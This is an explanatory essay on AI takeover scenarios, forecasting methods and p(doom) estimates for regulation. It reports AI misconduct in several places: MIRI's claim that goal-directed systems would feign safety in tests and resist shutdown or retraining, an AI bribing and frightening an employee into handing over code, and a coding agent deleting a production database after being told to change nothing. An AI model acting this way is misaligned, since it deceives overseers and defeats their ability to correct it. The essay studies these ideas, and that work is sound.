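# Superintelligence takeover scenarios as a basis for AI regulation, and why their probability is hard to estimate

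## What a takeover scenario is and what makes a risk measurable

A takeover scenario is an account of a possible future in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. This has never happened, but the worry is about as old as the computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for which over 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener already raised it. More recently, it has become a reason to demand laws. More than 71,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. Judging such a demand requires knowing exactly what the scenario claims and what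 kind of number its probability would be.

### Superintelligence, loss of control, takeover, existential risk

Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bills define the threshold differently, but the word always describes ability. A superintelligent system that reliably did what people asked would not have taken control.

Regulators use the term "loss of control", which covers much more than takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as advanced AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold, requiring only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, illustrate the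 difference with a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being told to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the European definition, but it wasn't one under the stricter Singapore definition, since people had no trouble regaining control afterwards.

A takeover requires AI systems to hold power over humanity as a whole, in a way that people cannot reverse. If a model keeps running after an operator orders it to shut down, and an engineer then cuts its power, Stix and colleagues would call this a deviation, meaning a failure that does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. If the model has copied itself to servers nobody can find and drains bank accounts from there, people have lost control of it by any definition, but this is not a takeover because they still run their governments and armies.

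Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, overlaps with all this without matching it. Terrorists who used an obedient AI to design a pathogen could end the species with no AI takeover at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise treats AI takeover separately from *human* takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. A takeover could also leave everyone alive. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, imagine AI systems with political control over humanity that still leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, and they do not count this as an existential catastrophe. Others would. (They call that outcome "loss of control", which is confusing, since regulators use the phrase for far smaller failures.)

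### The scenario as a chain of claims

*The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the strongest version of the takeover scenario. MIRI has studied the technical side of the issue for two decades and wants a worldwide halt to development. In its argument, somebody builds a superintelligence whose goals differ from ours, people fail to notice or correct this, the system is able to win a conflict with humanity, and the result is permanent. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. That figure is a p(doom), a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe on this scale. Such figures were the subject of a public dispute in September 2026.

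MIRI argues that somebody will build superintelligence because AI progress has no natural stopping place at human ability. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AI that can do AI research could speed up its own improvement. Cappelen and colleagues say MIRI's claim could fail in two ways, if the science proves too hard or if humanity bans the research. They also consider an objection, discussed by the philosopher David Chalmers, that intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities with no common scale, so that "smarter than humans overall" has no definite meaning. This is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but it weakens the takeover scenario less than it seems to, because millions of AIs of roughly human ability might be dangerous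 enough if they were in charge of much of the economy and its weapons.

MIRI says an AI system has goals if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish does this on a board, without having feelings about it. MIRI holds that long, difficult projects demand this kind of persistence, so companies that want AI to carry out such projects will end up with goal-directed AI. They will not be able to choose the goals, though, because engineers train modern systems rather than design them, and training can instil a goal other than the intended one. Natural selection, for example, "trained" humans to pass on their genes, but they also developed a taste for junk food. Bengio and colleagues describe a small laboratory example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the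 coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. These examples show that training can instil unintended goals, but not how often it does, and MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

Being switched off or retrained gets in the way of almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to resist both. The simplest way to do that is to behave well until resistance can succeed, which could keep people from noticing and fixing the problem. MIRI concludes that no amount of testing without a real chance to seize power can show what a system will do once it has one. This step in the argument is the hardest to debate. If a dangerous system would also behave well in tests, good results can do little to reassure anyone who accepts the argument, and a sceptic will object that nothing could count against it. MIRI would answer that the difficulty comes from the situation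 and was not invented to protect the theory. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Cappelen and colleagues are less hopeful, because oversight has to get closer to perfect as systems become more powerful.

MIRI's lower bound for what a superintelligence could bring to a conflict against humans is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, each doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments take time however fast one thinks, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't get the shopping done a hundred times faster. Besides ability and inclination, Bengio and colleagues list a further condition, which is that somebody has to deploy the system where it has access to things that matter, such as power grids, money or cloud computing.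 MIRI considers this barely an obstacle, since people build AI to have an effect on the world and give it access for that reason.

The last claim, that the takeover would be permanent, separates the scenario from ordinary disasters, after which survivors can try again. A system with goals unrelated to human interests would have uses for the resources people live on, and a reason to stop them from building a rival. MIRI argues that the economic law of comparative advantage would not protect humans from such a system. Under that law, even a superior party gains from trading with a weaker one, but MIRI says the weaker party loses this protection once the stronger gains more by overpowering it than by trading with it. MIRI's example is the fate of surplus horses after cars replaced them.

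The scenario depends on all of these claims being true. A reader who rejects any one of them can reject MIRI's conclusion, but has not ruled out that AI could kill everyone in some other way.

### Five routes to extinction

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, is written for people who hear warnings that AI could kill everyone and ask how. It sorts events in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans into five types, according to who intended the killing: a state, an institution, individuals, an AI, or nobody. It illustrates each type with a story.

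In the unintentional story, robots become cheap and well liked, some countries grant them legal rights, and voters start to elect AI politicians, who are good at the job. Robots come to do most of the world's producing and consuming. Farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops. Humans are by then a small minority of customers and voters, and most of them starve. In the story about states, governments let drone fleets guard their borders under automatic rules of retaliation, and one violation triggers the next until the fleets are fighting a world war. In the third, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen, having kept the vaccine to bargain with. In the fourth, a small group rehearses mass murder in simulated worlds until the plan works. Only the fifth story resembles MIRI's. In it, a social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into handing over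 the code of a stronger system, and the two systems seize the internet together.

The five stories are not evidence that any of them is likely. The categories cover every case by logic alone, and each added detail makes a story less probable, even if it makes the story easier to picture. But the classification suggests that "AI kills everyone" is better treated as several events, each with its own probability. An off switch, or a test that catches deceptive models, could help in the social media AI story but would do almost nothing in the farmland story. Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction between active loss of control, where a system works against oversight, and passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI until they can no longer exercise control. Their analysis concentrates on the active kind. Some of the five stories are also not takeovers, since the drone war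 could end with no AI ruling anything. Conversely, Critch and Tsimerman count only killings, so their scheme leaves out any takeover that left everyone alive.

### What a measurable risk has that this one lacks

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The usual way to combine them is to multiply. The mathematician Gowers (2026) does this in passing in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is right, since that is a thousandth of the world's population, but nobody can check whether a given piece of research lowers the probability by 0.1%, by a tenth as much, or at all. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to press any particular view of the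 risk on readers.

Severity is also uncertain. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 described an outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its cost. We know even less about the probability, and two distinctions help explain why.

One distinction is between uncertainty due to chance, which specialists call aleatoric, and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic. Before someone throws a fair die, no amount of study will improve on one-in-six odds for each number. Once the die has landed under a cup, the result is fixed, and people could learn it by lifting the cup. Uncertainty about whether today's training methods would give a superintelligence the goals its developers intend is mostly epistemic, since there is presumably an answer and research might find part of it. Whether rival governments would agree on a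 treaty in time depends more on chance.

The other distinction is between probabilities based on counts and those based on judgement. An insurer who puts a driver's chance of a crash at one in twenty has counted crashes among similar drivers. MIRI's leadership has no such count. Its figure of "above 90%" is a subjective probability, which expresses how confident a few people are after thinking about the arguments. People act sensibly on such judgements every day, but stating one as a percentage does not make it as authoritative as a figure based on counts.

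A risk is measurable if people can estimate its frequency and size from observed cases or repeatable tests. Car accidents meet this standard easily. Police and insurers record millions of them, so next year's total is fairly predictable even though nobody knows which drivers will crash. The risk of a large asteroid collision is harder to estimate because the past cases are few and mostly very old. But astronomers can count the asteroids and use well-tested physics to calculate their orbits, which makes up for much of the missing data. A superintelligence takeover has no past cases, and no comparably strong theory predicts how a superintelligence would behave. Takeover is therefore a speculative risk, which people infer from arguments about events that have not occurred.

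Calling a risk "speculative" describes the kind of evidence for it, and a speculative risk can turn out to be real or not. In 1969 NASA quarantined the first astronauts back from the Moon in case they carried lunar germs, and there were none. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued from theory and laboratory chemistry that the gases in spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, eleven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In policy debates, however, people often use "speculative" to dismiss a risk. The Institute for Security and Technology complains in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that policy circles tend to treat loss of control as close to science fiction.

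Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use "speculative" in this sense, as a grade for evidence. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that a system would need to escape control, or that would help it do so. They graded the evidence for a system's ability to copy itself without human help as "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. They graded loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", based on models released up to mid-2025. They stress that this grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability, so it can't be multiplied by severity to calculate the risk.

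Cappelen and colleagues point out that people who expect no catastrophe also rely on predictions without precedent: that progress will stall, that a worldwide ban will hold, that the systems' goals will be harmless, or that oversight will never fail. They want sceptics to say which of these predictions they are relying on. That seems a reasonable request to make of anyone who calls the danger negligible, but it has less force against someone who declines to give any probability.

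Governments cannot avoid deciding, because postponing a law is also a decision. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. For car accidents, a ministry can compare the cost of a rule with the number of deaths it is likely to prevent. For an AI takeover, it has an argument and laboratory results whose relevance is disputed, and it would get no second chance after a takeover. This raises the question of what a government may do about a grave risk whose probability nobody can establish.

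## Why past cases, theory and step-by-step models do not fix the probability

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has found a better basis for these probabilities than personal confidence, and that the published figures mislead governments. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence. They think people should ask the same of anyone who gives a percentage for human extinction by AI.

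Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count similar past events, as car insurers do, or reason from a trusted model of how the world works. Sherlock Holmes uses such a model when he puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and that everything else about his behaviour is predictable. A forecaster can also appeal to personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this still requires past cases or a theory, and only spares the forecaster from explaining where the number comes from.

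They don't object to companies using such guesses. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification that doesn't rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a political claim, and a reader can doubt it while agreeing with them about the probability estimates.

### Extinct species, industrial revolutions and accidents

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. To estimate a driver's accident risk, a car insurer might start with all drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age and type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI catastrophe, they mention three proposed classes: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed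 many people. They briefly dismiss all three because none bears on whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, which suggests about a one in 10,000 chance of dying out in a given century. Someone worried about AI would instead pick a narrower class, human species that came to share the world with a more capable one. The Neanderthals and the Denisovans are both gone, which suggests a probability close to one, although scientists disagree about how much our ancestors had to do with it. Fossils can't settle which class to use. To choose, a forecaster must already have a view on whether AI would stand to us as we stood to the Neanderthals, which is the question in dispute.

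There have been perhaps two great transformations, farming and industry, and humanity survived both. Under a rule proposed by the mathematician Laplace, something that has failed to happen in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. With two trials, that gives a one in four chance that humanity would not survive the next transformation. This figure is not credible, because it comes almost entirely from the rule and hardly at all from the history. The history is also a biased sample, since people can only count the transformations that people survived.

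Accidents offer far more data, but even the worst of them killed a tiny fraction of humanity. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tries to estimate the chance of human extinction from data on terrorist attacks, which have unusually good records. Researchers had listed over 13,000 attacks from a 50-year period and found that the death tolls followed a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. titotal extended this pattern to the death of all humans and got a three in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, but advised readers not to take the result very seriously. The pattern had held across three orders of magnitude, and the extension needed seven more. If attacks become rarer slightly faster than the pattern predicts at higher death tolls,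 the chance could be a thousand times lower. The constant factor had also changed a good deal within those 50 years.

AI has caused too few deaths to establish such a trend. Any trend would, titotal expects, give a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

### What physics does for asteroids

Extending a trend far beyond the data can work. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists can still estimate how often one happens. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists use data on thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls as energy rises, then extend this relationship to large impacts. Using measurements from nuclear weapons tests and some physics, scientists also calculate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken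 the sky and ruin world agriculture. They then take the estimated frequency of impacts above that size as the risk.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (*Probing the Improbable*, 2008) cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact. They divide this kind of estimate into three parts, using the example of a single asteroid that might hit the Earth. The theory is Newton's mechanics or general relativity. The model applies the theory to particular bodies with measured positions, speeds and masses, and involves choices such as whether to include the pull of other planets. The calculation produces the number. Each part can contain mistakes, but centuries of observation have tested the theory, and it applies to large rocks as well as small ones.

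To copy this method for AI, a forecaster would need something measurable today, a known relationship between it and a takeover, and a threshold above which takeovers happen. Computing power is measurable, and some researchers have tried to use it to predict when human-level AI will arrive. They assume that such AI needs about as many computations as a human brain, and make further assumptions about how many that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much weaker than those behind the asteroid estimate. Even if the assumptions were correct, they would only help predict when a capable system will arrive. No known law connects computing power to the goals a system will have, or to whether people would notice bad goals in time.

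There is also less reason to think that small AI failures resemble a takeover than that small rocks fall in the same way as large ones. If MIRI is right that a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win, we could learn little about a takeover from any number of harmless failures. If MIRI is wrong, small failures might be informative, but someone would still have to find out how their frequency changes as systems become more capable.

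titotal points out that we can reliably estimate the chance of a dinosaur-killing asteroid hitting the Earth, but not the chance that people would manage to deflect it. Most of the uncertainty about an AI takeover is like the uncertainty about deflection, because it concerns what engineers, companies and governments will do.

### The reply that no reference class is ever correct

One objection is that forecasters make useful forecasts without ever finding a perfect reference class. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, gives the example of Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. No country had ever left the euro, but one could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor quote this example and largely accept it, agreeing that no class is ever clearly correct and that analysts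 choose one by intuition. The past becomes a steadily worse guide as one moves from coin tosses to car accidents to political crises, and they think it is a much worse guide to extinction by AI than to any political crisis.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned NASA. Those engineers, like people assessing AI risk, had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities that experts derive from qualitative judgement, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

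The comparison is partly fair, but Boisjoly's team knew much more about their problem than anyone knows about superintelligence. They had examined the rubber seals from earlier flights, some of which showed damage, and could test in a laboratory how the rubber behaved in the cold. Both sides say this is a difference of degree, but they disagree about what to do when it is extreme. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability based on so little evidence will not persuade a sceptic, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* rightly argues that a government may have to decide before it has a better estimate.

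Narayanan and Kapoor also don't always keep to their own standard. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, partly because such restrictions "are likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). This is a claim about how a policy would change a probability that they say nobody can estimate, and it has no better reference class than the claims they criticise. Their other recommendation, to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on an estimate. But, as a reader objects in a comment under the essay, policies chosen this way might be badly inadequate if the risk turned out to be high.

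### An unclear event with no baseline

Even if forecasters settled on a reference class, they would still have to agree on which event to forecast, such as extinction or takeover. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity, but warns that his wording is too loose for a prediction market.

Estimates are also hard to compare because they use different conditions and deadlines. Carlsmith's original figure of about 5% covers the years up to 2070 and allows for the possibility that nobody can build the relevant systems by then. The Future Fund, a grant-maker, gave 15% with no end date, assuming that someone does build advanced AI. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), an entry in the fund's essay contest, points out that the two figures don't necessarily conflict. In public debate, people tend to leave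 out the conditions and compare only the percentages.

Stricter definitions help, but they can leave out what matters. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, the combined forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus for "human-machine intelligence parity before 2040" was 96%. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the 96%, but thought that parity in this sense meant little for policy. Carlsmith similarly worries that a very precise definition of takeover would exclude many of the scenarios that people care about.

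The probability of a takeover also depends on what people do about the risk, so a government judging a law needs to compare the probability with the law and without it. Another comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why the probability without the law is so hard to estimate for AI. With asteroids, the baseline is clear, because they keep to their orbits if people do nothing. If we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the overall probability of disaster would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. Humans cause climate change, but analysts can still describe a world in which emissions continue and nobody tries to reduce them. AI has no such baseline. If people do nothing at all, nobody builds AI and there is no risk. If companies build it as they normally would, they already spend effort on making it do what customers want, which is also part of making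 it safe.

Carlsmith expects people to respond if AI systems cause harm. If systems stole money or seized infrastructure, for example, the response could include product recalls, new laws, international agreements or bans on certain systems. There are loose precedents: accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries like the United States, and we have so far refrained from cloning humans. His 5% estimate therefore includes a guess about future regulation. A government that decided not to regulate because the risk seemed too low would remove one of the reasons for the low estimate.

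The comment goes too far in concluding that the missing baseline makes probabilities useless for AI policy, because forecasters can state which policy their numbers assume, for example that no country passes any new AI law before 2035. MIRI's leadership roughly does this, since its figure assumes no aggressive policy response. Such forecasters would still have to guess how much safety work companies would do voluntarily and how the public would react to accidents, but they would all be assuming the same policy.

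### Allowing for the model's own mistakes

Any argument that produces a probability might be wrong, and the probability it produces can't include that possibility. Ord and colleagues express this in a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*. A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*). Suppose that it puts this at one in a billion, that there is a one in a thousand chance of a flaw in its argument, and that the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if there were a flaw. The true risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

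An error rate of one in a thousand is a low estimate for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Simple mistakes can also ruin careful work. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

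Ord and colleagues developed the formula with particle colliders in mind, since some people had feared that colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should treat such fears, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if physicists have excellent reasons for thinking a collider safe, the chance of a mistake in their reasoning is far larger than that, so the figure can't be the actual probability of disaster.

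Applied to AI, the formula raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. A sceptic who has an argument for one in a billion should raise the figure, because the risk is almost certainly higher if the argument fails. MIRI's leaders, at above 90%, should lower theirs for the same reason, unless they have already allowed for errors in their argument. Ord and colleagues say that the correction hardly matters for estimates in the middle, but this holds only when the argument is very likely to be sound, as in their example, where 10% becomes 10.001%. Arguments about superintelligence are less secure. Suppose that a model gives a 5% chance of takeover, and that someone considers the model as likely to be flawed as sound. The overall figure is just over 2.5% if the risk given a flaw is 0.1%, and 17.5% if that risk is 30%. The result depends mainly on the risk given a flaw, which the model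 does not estimate. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters who take the correction seriously must end up guessing.

A second argument can reduce the risk of error if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of containing a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. Astronomers, for example, can check an orbit using separate observations and software. But arguments about takeover usually share their main assumptions, such as that long projects require goal-directed AI, so one mistake could invalidate several of them.

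### Multiplying the steps

Dividing a scenario into steps may help if nobody can estimate its probability directly. The forecaster lists the steps that must all happen, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Carlsmith published the best-known estimate of this type in 2021, when he worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Probability that it and all earlier premises hold |
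|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks which bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against people's wishes than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
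| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number, which are easier to dispute than a bare 5%. He puts the third premise at only 40% partly because an AI successfully pretending to be safe is a fairly specific outcome to expect, especially when people are looking out for it. For the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that damage on that scale is still far from humanity losing power altogether. Readers can also substitute their own numbers. Anyone who now considers the first premise certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the result to 7.9%.

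But the procedure doesn't make the inputs more reliable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. In May 2022, he added a note putting the probability above 10%, without publishing new numbers for the premises. He also has general doubts about the exercise, because the scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and predictions of that sort usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discusses it with are also friends and colleagues who already worry about AI.

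Sceptics can argue that Carlsmith's list leaves out steps. His 5% is too high if, for example, a takeover also requires that no other AI system stops it and he didn't have this in mind when he chose his numbers. People who are more worried reply that a takeover could happen in ways the list doesn't cover. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of Carlsmith's definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith agrees, and describes his 5% as a lower bound to which he would add perhaps one or two percentage points to account for these cases.

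Adding steps can also lower the estimate by itself. Cautious people dislike giving any claim more than 90%, and ten claims at 90% multiply to 35%, while twenty multiply to 12%. Carlsmith tried to guard against this with a version that has only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is a weak check because he chose the numbers to be consistent with the longer version and admits that he had got used to thinking in six steps. Using fewer steps can also make the estimate too high, because a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to go wrong.

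titotal recalls an instructive failure. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, and six halves multiply to 1.6%. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that the estimate had been far too low. The most likely mistake was to treat the stages as if they were nearly unrelated, when a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was also likely to survive the rest. titotal doesn't conclude that forecasters should stop counting stages. Outsiders really do have to pass all of them, and someone who ignored this would have overrated earlier candidates who led the polls briefly and then collapsed.

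### When the steps are themselves uncertain

Bates adapted Carlsmith's structure to see what happens if we treat the probability of each step as uncertain. Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming that someone builds human-level AI. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. For the experts alone, multiplying gave 29.6% and asking directly gave 39.1%. Both gaps fit the suspicion that multiplying steps lowers the result. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer separately for each step and multiplied the answers. The main estimate from these simulations was 1.6%.

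A simpler example helps explain such a large drop. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and the probability of each step is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, for an average of 0.5. If these values are independent of one another, the mean of their product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. (The match with Bates's figure is a coincidence.) But the median is only 0.07%, the product of three high and three low values. The mean is so much larger because in one case out of 64 all six values are high, giving a product of 53%, and that case supplies more than half of the mean.

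Now suppose the six values rise and fall together. Half the time they are all 0.9, and the product is 53%. The other half they are all 0.1, and the product is one in a million. The mean is now 26.6%, seventeen times higher than before, although each value still averages 0.5. A forecaster who published only the six averages would leave out the correlation that caused this increase.

The example also shows that uncertainty about the steps doesn't by itself reduce the mean. Six steps, each with a known probability of 0.5, would also give 1.6%. Much of the fall in Bates's figure comes from averaging the simulations by the geometric mean of the odds. This method turns each probability into odds (20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and turns the result back into a probability. A few tiny values can pull this average down a long way. In the six-step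 example, it rises only from about 0.07% if the steps are independent to 0.11% if they move together, while the simple mean rises seventeenfold.

Bates grants that people could dispute whether 1.6% is fair odds for a bet. The geometric mean of the odds can be far from the actual chance of an event. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between a second fair coin and a weighted one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the chosen coin lands heads is 25.5%, the simple mean of 50% and 1%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Bates later put the simple mean of the simulations at around 9.6%. Keeping each respondent's answers together, instead of mixing them with other people's, raised it to around 17.3%, because respondents who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others.

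Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated, relies on a single list of steps, and assumes that only one such AI ever exists. The spread of the results is still informative despite these weaknesses. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. If the respondents' opinions are any guide, it would be more valuable to find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world than to refine the average.

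Nobody knows how strongly the steps are connected. If AI improves very quickly, people will have less time to learn from early failures, which makes both serious damage and permanent loss of power more likely. That would make the steps positively correlated and raise the mean. A disaster that cost a trillion dollars might instead frighten governments into a crackdown, which would make the final steps less likely. Carlsmith describes both possibilities, but there are no data to calculate their relative strength.

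Some recent work lists the steps without multiplying their probabilities. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out six conditions for a takeover within days or weeks of a superintelligence appearing. For instance, the system must have or quickly acquire the knowledge it needs, and quickly turn that knowledge into control. Luuk assigns no probabilities to these conditions and says that disagreements about fast takeover depend on which condition people find implausible. Luuk finds fast learning implausible where it requires physical experiments, because a superintelligence would have to wait for the results. This seems a better use for a list of steps than calculating a precise probability, because two people can use it to see where they disagree, even if neither can prove the other wrong.

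### Borrowing from insurers

Insurers sometimes have to estimate the losses from disasters that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with 100 pounds of explosive, a stated amount of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. The insurers had to estimate their payouts for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

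Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency multiplies the two, adds the result to those for other scenarios, publishes everything and starts again with a new story. A scenario with a 1% chance per year and a cost of $50 billion, for example, would add $500 million to the expected annual loss. The aim is to get people to imagine events that nobody had thought of. Analysts who rely only on history count these unprecedented events as zero unless they happen to think of them.

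Writers and underwriters are kept separate because people who write frightening stories may come to believe them. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can look at a story coldly and give it a very low frequency. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are as anxious as the writers, and whose exaggerated estimates could wrongly lead a regulator to prohibit or delay a technology. They warn against answering every imagined apocalypse with the strictest possible rules.

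For takeover, the method could supply some of the detail that Stix and colleagues found missing from most loss-of-control scenarios. An underwriter would have to ask which systems would fail first, how long they would be down and who would pay. Insurers could probably price a month without electricity in a large region, whatever caused it. Detailed scenarios also help identify where someone could intervene. In one from Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses AI to find a poison that is cheap to make, produces it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it in New York subway cars. Writing out these steps makes it clear that the authorities could watch for the original request to the AI, check laboratories for the ingredients and warn passengers.

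The method is much weaker on frequency. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked what the bomb would cost, but not how likely it was. Carpenter and colleagues ask about both, but they acknowledge that for imagined events "there is no reality check", and underwriters have no past takeovers to consult. The method's mathematics allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero. An insurer would notice if they didn't over thousands of car accidents, but for a takeover, the estimates could all be too high or all too low and nobody would find out. The mathematics also requires the average loss to be finite, so it cannot accommodate the view that extinction is an infinite loss.

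Carpenter and colleagues list other limits. Their basic model treats disasters as independent, but a power grid failure would soon spread to transport and finance. Writers may keep producing stories like the ones they already know. An AI trying to escape control might also learn which scenarios people had prepared for and choose a different one. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, but this would also hide them from outsiders who might have spotted mistakes in the estimates.

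## What expert forecasts say and why they cannot be scored

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Insiders had made similar statements for years, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, isn't sure why this one provoked such a strong reaction. The reason may be its timing, soon after an AI-powered hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

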